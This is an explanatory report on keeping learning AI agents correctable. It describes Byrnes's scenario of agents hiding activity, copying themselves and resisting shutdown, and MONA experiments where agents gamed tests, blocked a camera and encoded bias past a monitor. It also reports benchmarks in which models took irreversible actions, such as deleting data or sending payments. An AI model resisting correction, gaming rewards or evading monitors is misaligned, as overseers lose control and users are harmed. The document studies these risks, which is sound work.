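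That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody is hurt" is true of a vast number of histories, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If people's values divide the future into a few broad groups like this, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem gives serious reason to worry about objectives with many unrelated details, but it doesn't establish how detailed human wishes are.

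### Risk from competence

In this model, a highly capable agent is dangerous because it can find the thresholds, work out that loosening them will lower the outage count, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent with a random policy is safe because its change would break the build and an engineer would reject it.

The paper's third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, states that for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

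Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a policy for moving too far from a trusted one. The researchers used such a penalty to keep an insulin policy close to doctors' doses, and a utility could use one to keep its agent close to the changes its engineers normally make. The utility would lose some of the benefit of optimisation, because an agent held close to ordinary practice rarely finds anything its engineers would not have tried.

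### What a stream of complaints can convey

Marklund and colleagues write that fixing the reward in advance is clearly not the best approach, and they name continual updating as a candidate solution. The designer could react to what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues do not claim that an objective people keep updating leads to catastrophe, but they leave open under what conditions updating would prevent one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for frequent updates does not settle this either, because it requires a person who can see everything that matters.

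Their bound does allow a rough estimate of how long people would need to explain themselves. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit. With D at 4 bits, the minimum times are:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Bits needed | Ten ratings a day | A million ratings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 days | under a day |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 1,100 years | 4 days |
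| 1 in a billion | 4 billion | 1.1 million years | 11 years |

Real ratings carry much less information. If a customer is satisfied on 99 days out of 100, each day's rating conveys only about 0.08 bits on average. And when a million customers lose power on the same evening, they are mostly reporting the same fact. Written complaints can convey more. A 3,000-character complaint takes up 24,000 bits at the usual 8 bits per character, though much of that may be irrelevant detail.

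Defenders of reward correction have two good replies. First, an agent built on a language model has read an enormous amount about what people like and dislike, so complaints don't have to supply every bit of information. Second, continual updating removes the need to plan for every contingency. Once the agent knows which outcomes are attainable, people only have to guide it among those, which in the simple case above brings the 4 million bits back down to about four.

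But those four bits have to arrive before the agent acts. An engineer who hears about the thresholds beforehand can prevent the blackout with a single "no". A million complaints on the evening of the blackout can't prevent it, even though they carry more information.

### When the agent plans around the correction

Byrnes, who works full time on making reinforcement-learning agents safe, thinks the agent itself will become the obstacle. In his post on Silver and Sutton's proposal, he describes what he calls the usual agent debugging loop. Developers train an agent and watch it. If it does something they didn't want, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this is a great approach for today. His argument that it will eventually fail runs as follows:

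1. Developers will build agents that are better and better at planning in the real world.
2. Good planning includes preparing for obstacles. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.
3. If an agent is pursuing something its developers don't want, their habit of switching it off or editing it is an obstacle.
4. A capable enough agent will therefore choose plans that survive this, for instance by hiding what it is doing, gathering resources and copying itself elsewhere.
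5. From then on, developers can no longer correct it by switching it off and trying again.

Before that point, Byrnes expects the loop to produce impressive demonstrations and large profits, which would make it look reliable. If developers see warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at deception, he expects them to train the visible behaviour away and congratulate themselves.

Byrnes also gives a more technical reason. Many reinforcement-learning agents judge a plan with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. The agent corrects this estimate only after it has carried out the plan and received the actual reward. That delay is fine when the agent plans to take a different route to work, but when it plans to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, Byrnes writes, "an after-the-fact update is already too late."

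In the discussion under the post, he adds a qualification that favours Silver and Sutton. He says an agent that learns continuously normally corrects its own misjudgements, because each new action produces a reward and stops being new. The two exceptions he names are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids exploring. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton less about learning than the tone of his post suggests, though he believes the exceptions include the end of human control.

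Silver and Sutton would presumably point to their two-level design, in which users' feedback adjusts the reward. Byrnes reads this as a small learning system inside the reward function that sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as body mass index, profits or "likes". He argues that a clever method of choosing the weights doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every possible setting. Making users' feedback the final goal doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent could raise its score by pressuring or deceiving the users.

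This objection depends on the claim that every setting is dangerous. For a fitness assistant of modest ability, some settings are clearly better than others, and changing the setting from steps to swimming helps the user's knee. The objection is stronger for the grid agent because outages, costs, test results and customer ratings are all measurements, and an agent that controls the software can change what many of the instruments record.

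Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered in a thread. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggests that people are projecting their fears onto AIs that do not yet exist. Byrnes points out that Sutton is willing to reason about future agents when he predicts what they will be able to do. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some of those who stoke it benefit from it. He does not address the argument about planning in either remark.

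### Whether ordinary correction will keep working

Byrnes seems to expect the debugging loop to keep working on systems like OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025 that sometimes lied about its work. A company can see flagrant lying and cheating, so it can penalise them just as it rewards correct answers. He warns instead about later agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning.

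A commenter on the post is more hopeful about those agents too. The commenter argues that if AI researchers learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, AI progress will stall until somebody works out how to reward real results. The solution might also help make agents safe. If so, companies would have to solve much of the safety problem before they could build extremely capable agents.

Byrnes answers with a hypothetical agent that gets reward only when its owner presses a button. The owner waits to press it until the agent has earned a billion dollars and the money has been in the bank for some time. Fake success brings no reward, so the agent has to become really capable. But nobody has taught it to care about its owner, so it has a reason to seize the button once it can. The commenter doubts that an agent could do such work in the open without either seizing the button or being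 much safer than Byrnes assumes.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about money, because a bank balance is easy to check. His button would work less well for the grid. A utility would have to wait decades to be sure that its agent had not raised the risk of a rare blackout, so it would probably press the button early and go back to rewarding a low outage count.

The main disagreement is over the third step of Byrnes's argument, that the agent will treat correction as an obstacle. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, agrees that almost any goal has this effect, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Earlier research on the "off-switch game" found that an agent has a reason to welcome correction if it is trying to serve someone and is unsure what they want. But Hudson notes that this result assumes the agent already has the right aim, and giving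 it that aim is the hard part.

Hudson proposes changing the goal so that the agent has no reason to resist updates. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its new reward for an action is the total reward it could expect under its old goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent receives this reward immediately, along with a small bonus if it accepts updates, and ignores later rewards.

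Hudson's example is an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It could first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With some invented values, the choices look like this:

| Action | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
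| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the old goal, the agent refuses to shut down, or makes the detour if its designers forbid refusal. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the method works for a wide class of goals without loss of performance. It produced the intended behaviour in small simulated worlds. Adding the idea to language models' instructions greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

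The method requires that blocking an update always reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, and developers would have to get a powerful agent to learn the new goal accurately. If they succeeded, Byrnes's third step would fail, but the grid would still be in danger. The agent loosened the thresholds because that raised its reward, and it would do the same under Hudson's version of that reward. It would accept a correction at any time, but the utility would first have to know that one was needed.

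### Corrections per plan

How often people can intervene during a plan depends on its length:

corrections per plan = time the plan takes ÷ correction lag

During a 90-day plan, an agent's rewards could be corrected 432 times if each correction took five hours, as Cursor's training cycle did, but only once if each took 46 days, the time between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's account of its new rewards.

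METR measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes about half the time. This is a measure of difficulty, and the agent may need far less time than the person. The test tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, so a long time horizon on them does not guarantee that the agent can run a grid competently.

The difference between human time and agent time matters for oversight. If a manager reviews work once a day, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person and never stops will do 30 times as much work between reviews as a person who works eight hours a day.

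| Task length in human working time | Reviews while a person does it | Time the agent takes | Reviews while the agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 48 minutes | 0 |
| 40 hours | 5 | 4 hours | 0 |
| 160 hours | 20 | 16 hours | 0 |
| 2,000 hours | 250 | 8 days 8 hours | 8 |

The manager could restore the original number of reviews by making the agent stop after every eight hours' worth of human work. A 160-hour job would then take the agent 20 days, which would remove most of the reason for using a fast agent.

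The number of reviews also doesn't measure how useful they are. If the blackout is ten years away, a manager could hold more than 3,000 daily reviews and learn only that outages had fallen again.

### What learning theory says about late feedback

*Online learning* is the mathematical study of making repeated choices and learning from the results. Researchers in this field measure *regret*, which is how much worse the learner does in total than if it had repeated the single best choice every time. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay increases regret by an amount that depends on the kind of problem.

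If the results of each choice vary randomly but their probabilities stay fixed, delay adds a roughly constant amount to the regret. Suppose a utility chooses every day between two suppliers, one of which costs $100 a day more, and the bills arrive 30 days late. The delay adds at most about $3,000. Over ten years that is less than a dollar a day, so the delay makes little difference to a learner with a long horizon.

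If the results can change in any way at all, even as though an opponent were choosing them, Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies the regret. Later work improved on this for learners that see only the result of the option they chose. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, proved a bound that grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, with the square root of

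(number of options + delay) × number of rounds

With 100 options, a delay of 30 rounds raises this bound by only about 14 percent.

These results support Silver and Sutton wherever mistakes do little harm and the learner can try again. The mathematics assumes that each round's loss is bounded and that the learner faces the same options in every round, whatever it chose before. Choosing the wrong supplier costs $100, and the other supplier is still available the next day. In the fishery, by contrast, a bad year's catch reduced what anyone could catch later.

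In learning theory, a *trap* is a state from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes. If the grid agent's mistake costs the region $100 a day forever, the loss over ten years is $365,000, and it keeps growing after the agent has learned to avoid the mistake. Shortening the delay in correcting the agent's rewards doesn't help if its first mistake puts it in a trap.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

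In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. The article uses this term for systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. It also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

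Their main reason is that safety tests can't settle the matter. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may give it a real chance to escape control. If they are right, developers can't rely on trial and error, because the trial that reveals the problem may cause irreversible harm.

The ban would greatly limit what AI agents could do. Byrnes shares the worry about long-term planners, but he thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for AI with the general abilities of a person. He makes this point when discussing rewards that cover only a short period, which he considers safer but too limiting. Silver and Sutton want agents that accept short-term losses for later success, so the ban would rule out the most capable versions of what they propose. A supporter of Hudson's approach could also argue that regulators should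 consider whether an agent has any reason to resist correction, not only how far ahead it plans.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Regulators would have to decide how capable is too capable, and a company could connect several short-term agents into a system that pursues a long-term goal. Still, a rule that applies before anyone builds the agent does not depend on noticing harm in time, which is an advantage if even a few of the possible harms are permanent.

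Under such a ban, a utility could still use an agent that writes one piece of code at a time and earns its reward when the code passes that day's tests. This agent has no reason to plan for next year or protect itself from being replaced. But it could pass the tests by editing the simulator, so the engineers would have to keep the simulator where the agent can't change it.

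## Agents that ask for help before a mistake that cannot be undone

The power utility could also make its agent ask an engineer before it does anything unfamiliar, such as loosening the safety thresholds. Researchers have proved that an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes almost as well as the person it asks, while asking less and less often. The proofs depend on conditions that real agents only partly meet, and tests from 2026 show that language-model agents often act when they should ask.

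### Why trial and error fails when there are traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent can take action a or action b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 at each step. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 whatever it does next. A second world is identical except that a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no evidence to guide its first action. If it guesses wrong, it learns which action was right but can never receive a reward again.

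Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning exclude traps by assuming either that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it starts afresh after each attempt, as in a video game. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed under these assumptions for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a modest-looking goal leads to disaster. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they are in, whatever computable world they inhabit. The definition is forgiving, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help. Even so, such an agent has to keep trying everything:

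1. Suppose the agent gives up on some sequence of actions after trying it a number of times.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but where trying the sequence once more brings the highest reward forever.
3. In that world the agent would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent therefore never gives up on any sequence, including those that could destroy it.

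If a sequence has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. The theorem's only alternative to destruction is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't reach anything dangerous has lost much of its capacity to act. They also assume that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal reward forever.

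The theorem concerns what happens eventually and gives no timescale. Designers can also avoid its conclusion by accepting a weaker standard of performance. A Bayesian agent weighs the possible worlds by how likely they are, and it may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always yields a reward of 0.5, while an untested one might yield 1 now, later or never. Trying the untested action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the agent is then 99 percent sure that the action will never yield one, and stops trying it. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, although the agent may miss something better for the rest of its existence.

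### The chance of getting through every step

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent learn about dangerous actions without trying them. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. If it asks, the mentor tells it what they would do, and the agent does the same.

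The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, by which Plaut and colleagues mean any irreparable harm. If μ₁, μ₂, …, μ_T are the payoffs over T steps, then

chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step will probably cause one within 1,000 steps, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through all 1,000 steps, it needs a 99.999 percent chance at each step. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and by that measure an agent with a 99.9 percent chance at each step is almost perfect.

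Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes its payoffs, because it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely one was. Similarly, after five years without a blackout, the utility's customers still don't know how likely one was.

The agent judges situations it hasn't asked about using *local generalization*, the assumption that advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Specifically, it assumes that the difference in risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

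Even with this assumption, there are problems where an agent's chance of catastrophe approaches certainty as the number of steps grows, if the share of steps in which it asks for help shrinks toward zero. This happens even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. Local generalization keeps the risk of irreversible harm from each wrong guess low, at an average of 1 in 40,000 if L is 1. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through them all without irreversible harm is roughly 1 in 77,000.

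The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every combination of answers. For example, the family of rules "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few cases, both the regret and the share of steps with a question fall to zero as T grows. The condition on concentration is unnecessary if the family is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

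The algorithm keeps a finite list of candidate policies, each with a weight. At each step:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this candidate recommends.
3. It searches its record of past advice for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
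4. If that situation is close enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and adds it to the record.

The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the search limits the harm each error can do. Suppose a coding agent has asked 40 times about deleting temporary files and is about to delete a storage volume. It asks the mentor first because it has no record of the mentor deleting anything similar. It would ask even if it had safely read or copied that volume many times.

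This protection depends on the agent seeing its situation correctly. If the agent at PocketOS really believed its deletion would affect only the staging environment, the situation could have looked familiar, and the same algorithm might have let it proceed without asking for help.

### Earning a reward in a world with traps

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards, so the agent also has to do something useful, and lets each action permanently change what happens later. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a bad permanent state when the mentor would have reached a good one, its regret includes every later step. Under asymptotic optimality, those steps would not count against the agent because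 it had no better options left.

An agent can provably come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps. The main idea is that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, whatever the catastrophe may be, stays in roughly the same range of situations as the mentor and therefore earns roughly the same reward. Over T steps, the agent loses at most T + 1 times a bound on its regret about catastrophe, so this regret has to shrink as T grows.

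Knowledge still has to carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, comparing spots by size alone would mislead the agent, and it would need a measure that treats the two X-rays as different. The theorem requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar situations are, but detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an unsolved problem.

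The agent may also take a very long time to become independent. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Without its constant factors, the bound gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

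Describing a patient or a computer system would probably take far more than ten numbers. These figures are upper limits on the number of questions in hard cases, so a real agent might ask far fewer. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that starting it with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Kosoy had already proved a similar result for a simpler setting, in which the agent can delegate a step to an advisor. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about both the world and the advisor, and it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. The advisor never enters a trap, so neither does the agent as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list. An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead delegates only about ten times as many steps, so delegation quickly becomes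 rare. But the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor, which matters because Silver and Sutton don't want human judgement to limit their agents. The advisor only has to avoid traps and have some small chance of taking the best action. The agent gradually learns which of the advisor's possible actions is best. It still can't use strategies that no advisor would ever try, which are the discoveries Silver and Sutton most want to make possible.

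### Penalties for losing options

If an agent's reward includes a penalty for closing off options, the agent can also be careful without asking anyone for help. *Relative reachability* compares the states the agent can still reach with the states it could have reached by doing nothing.

Suppose a clean-up agent earns 5 for deleting old files and 3 for archiving them. Deleting them makes 60 percent of states unreachable, because those states require the files. Archiving them uses some storage, which makes 5 percent unreachable. If w is the weight of the penalty for making states unreachable, the agent scores 5 − 0.6w for deleting, 3 − 0.05w for archiving and 0 for doing nothing. It deletes the files if w is below about 3.6, archives them if w is between 3.6 and 60, and does nothing if w is higher. The designers therefore have to choose a weight that prevents damage without making the agent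 useless.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of other goals, which designers can pick at random. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses, so it could also discourage an agent from picking up an access token it doesn't need.

Both methods depend on how the designers define doing nothing. If they compare the present with the day the agent started, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it may stop a customer from deleting their own files. If they compare the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a file from scheduled deletion could collect the reward and then delete the file, because the file would have been gone anyway. The agent also has to predict which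 options an action will close off. If a fishery agent's model leaves out the threshold for collapse, the penalty for overfishing would come too late to prevent one.

Agents can try to learn from experience which changes are permanent. In a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues, which Plaut and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, the agent learns from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. This would work well for broken eggs, which never become whole again. But the method has no formal guarantee on regret, and the agent can't learn the order of events it has never seen. It may also conclude that a rare recovery is impossible, as PocketOS's founder nearly did before Railway found its disaster backups.

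### Whether language-model agents ask first

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair, but in the other, one detail is changed so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acted or always refused would get zero.

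The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent overall and 53.3 percent on the pairs about high-stakes actions. In their written responses, models held back about as often when a task would change something (63 percent) as when it only required a report (62 percent). Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because there wasn't enough simulated money.

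Newer models do better when they can see a warning sign. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to take irreversible actions such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. In most versions, two reservations matched the name, so the agent needed to find out which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search returned and compared 36 earlier agents with three of the latest Claude and GPT models:

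| What exists and what the search returns | Earlier agents that act | Newest models that act |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two reservations, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two reservations, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two reservations, both shown | 20% | 0% |

When the search results counted a second reservation, the newest models always opened its record and never cancelled anything. They nearly always cancelled the first reservation when the results gave no sign of a second. More intelligence would not help there, because Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent acts without asking equally often in any two cases it can't distinguish by looking. The people who build the search tool have to make it show that a second reservation exists.

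*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that agents look for evidence against a planned action, because a wrong action can pass every check that looks only for supporting evidence. In the flight example, an agent would search for another Sophia Silva instead of confirming that the first one matches, though this helps only if the search can find the second one.

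Adding a line to the instructions that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate from 54 percent to 9 percent. It also made them act less often when only one reservation existed. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action, the cautious ones acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the count, 11 told the user about their doubt in at most half of those cases, so users often had no warning that they might need to undo the action.

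### When a user tells the agent to stop asking

Silver and Sutton's agents would learn from people's dissatisfaction, and people often dislike being interrupted. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent remembers a complaint about interruptions. During small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the same model the note in a new session and assigned it simulated high-stakes tasks.

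Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took irreversible actions without the necessary check in less than 1 percent of runs. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. In one example, the user had correctly said that deleting an old to-do file needs no confirmation. The agent wrongly generalised from this and sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

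This is a failure of local generalization. The agents applied the same permission to the chores and the later tasks, although a model judge's median rating of the stakes, on a ten-point scale, was 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The notes were part of the cause, since 93 percent were broader than the user's instruction. But when the agents received the original conversation instead, they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of runs.

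The experiment changed only the agents' memories, not their weights, so it doesn't show that training on complaints would have the same effect. The risk seems similar, though, because users have reason to complain about every unnecessary question, and a necessary one may seem just as annoying at the time. Designers could keep complaints about questions out of the reward. They could also use a check outside the policy to require confirmation for certain actions, so that learning can't remove the requirement.

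### The cost of asking

Asking for help slows an agent down. Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and asks for help with 5 percent of them. If each answer takes two minutes, an hour's work takes two hours and 40 minutes, and the agent stops altogether when no one is there to answer. In some jobs, waiting is also dangerous. If an insulin pump asks a question while its user is asleep, it still has to set a dose until morning.

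*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives a good reason to accept some of this delay: an early irreversible action can limit every later correction in a task. An agent should therefore ask before it cancels the old flight, even if asking about the new one would be just as easy.

People may also approve an action without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the figure, since it was announcing a mode that prompts users less often.

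Hyrax describes, second-hand, a more direct test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An agent that asked less often might keep people more attentive, but even early in a session they missed about five dangerous commands in six. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they may pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

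The mentor in these theories acts in the agent's place instead of approving its plans. Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, explores by handing control to its mentor, who only has to behave safely and doesn't have to spot what is wrong with a plan. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger if an agent proposes it. Handing over control therefore gives better protection than asking for approval, though it takes far more of the person's time.

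This approach still requires a mentor who acts safely. In 1987, an agent setting the quota for northern cod could have asked the government's scientists and received advice that was honest and expert but badly mistaken. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

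## Judging actions before their results are known

A mentor who answers an agent's question judges an action before anyone has seen its results. Silver and Sutton want agents to rely much less on human prejudgement. But only a judgement made beforehand can prevent an overdose or the deletion of data that has no backup. Two training methods from 2025, MONA and RLHS, are meant to improve such judgements. Under Silver and Sutton's own design, an agent could also predict people's objections before it acts.

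### Strategies that people would have rejected

Silver and Sutton write that prejudging an agent's actions usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater underrates. Their evidence comes from systems that learned from results. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof checker. AlphaZero found new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world can correct such mistakes.

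*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An expert who scored each move in advance would have marked it down.

Farquhar and colleagues draw a different lesson from it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a discovery or exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which. Byrnes points out that this group worked at Google DeepMind alongside Silver. The two groups use strikingly similar language to describe AI strategies that people don't understand, but Silver wants to encourage such strategies, while Farquhar's group wants to avoid them.

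The value of having a human judge an action in advance depends largely on how much harm a failed attempt would do. A human judge would add little to AlphaProof, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the program tries again. But a bad dose from a medical agent may harm the patient irreversibly.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

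reward now + expected total of later rewards

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or an AI model, makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. Later rewards don't influence the agent's earlier choices, so the learning is short-sighted. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step.

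Suppose the power-grid agent first edits the simulator and later loosens the safety thresholds, earning a reward of 10 for fewer outages. The edit earns nothing by itself, but the loosened thresholds would fail the tests without it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the edit gets some of the credit for the later reward, so the agent learns to make it. Under MONA, the edit earns only what an engineer thinks it is worth. If the engineer sees no use for it, the agent has no reason to learn it, even if the engineer doesn't suspect a trick.

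Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack, meaning that at least two of the steps are necessary for the high score. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and was scored on the share of the tests the program passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers kept back.

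In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, while nationality always did. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one cost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

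0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The MONA agent reached roughly this score. The ordinary agent exceeded it, even though a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

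The third experiment used a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead found this trick, but the MONA agent did not. When MONA was used to retrain an agent that already blocked the camera every time, the agent unlearned the habit about as fast as a new agent learned the task. This is encouraging for experiential agents because language models retrained on new feedback have often failed to recover from a bad start. However, habits are much easier to change in a small grid.

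The researchers built these tasks to contain a hack, so the results show that MONA can remove one, but not how often this would matter in practice. They also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary agents to collude, but the agents never settled into colluding, and the comparison was inconclusive.

### What approval misses and what it costs

MONA doesn't help when a single action does the damage and the overseer rates it highly. The agent at PocketOS destroyed the database with one request. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm, but nobody can divide a delete command into harmless parts, so the overseer has to recognise the danger in the command itself.

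Approval also works only through training, so it makes a bad action less likely but cannot block one after the agent is released, whereas a mentor or a broker's order limit can. However, it gives the overseer more time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a prediction market or a whole research project could supply the approval for a training example. Either would be far too slow for an agent waiting to act.

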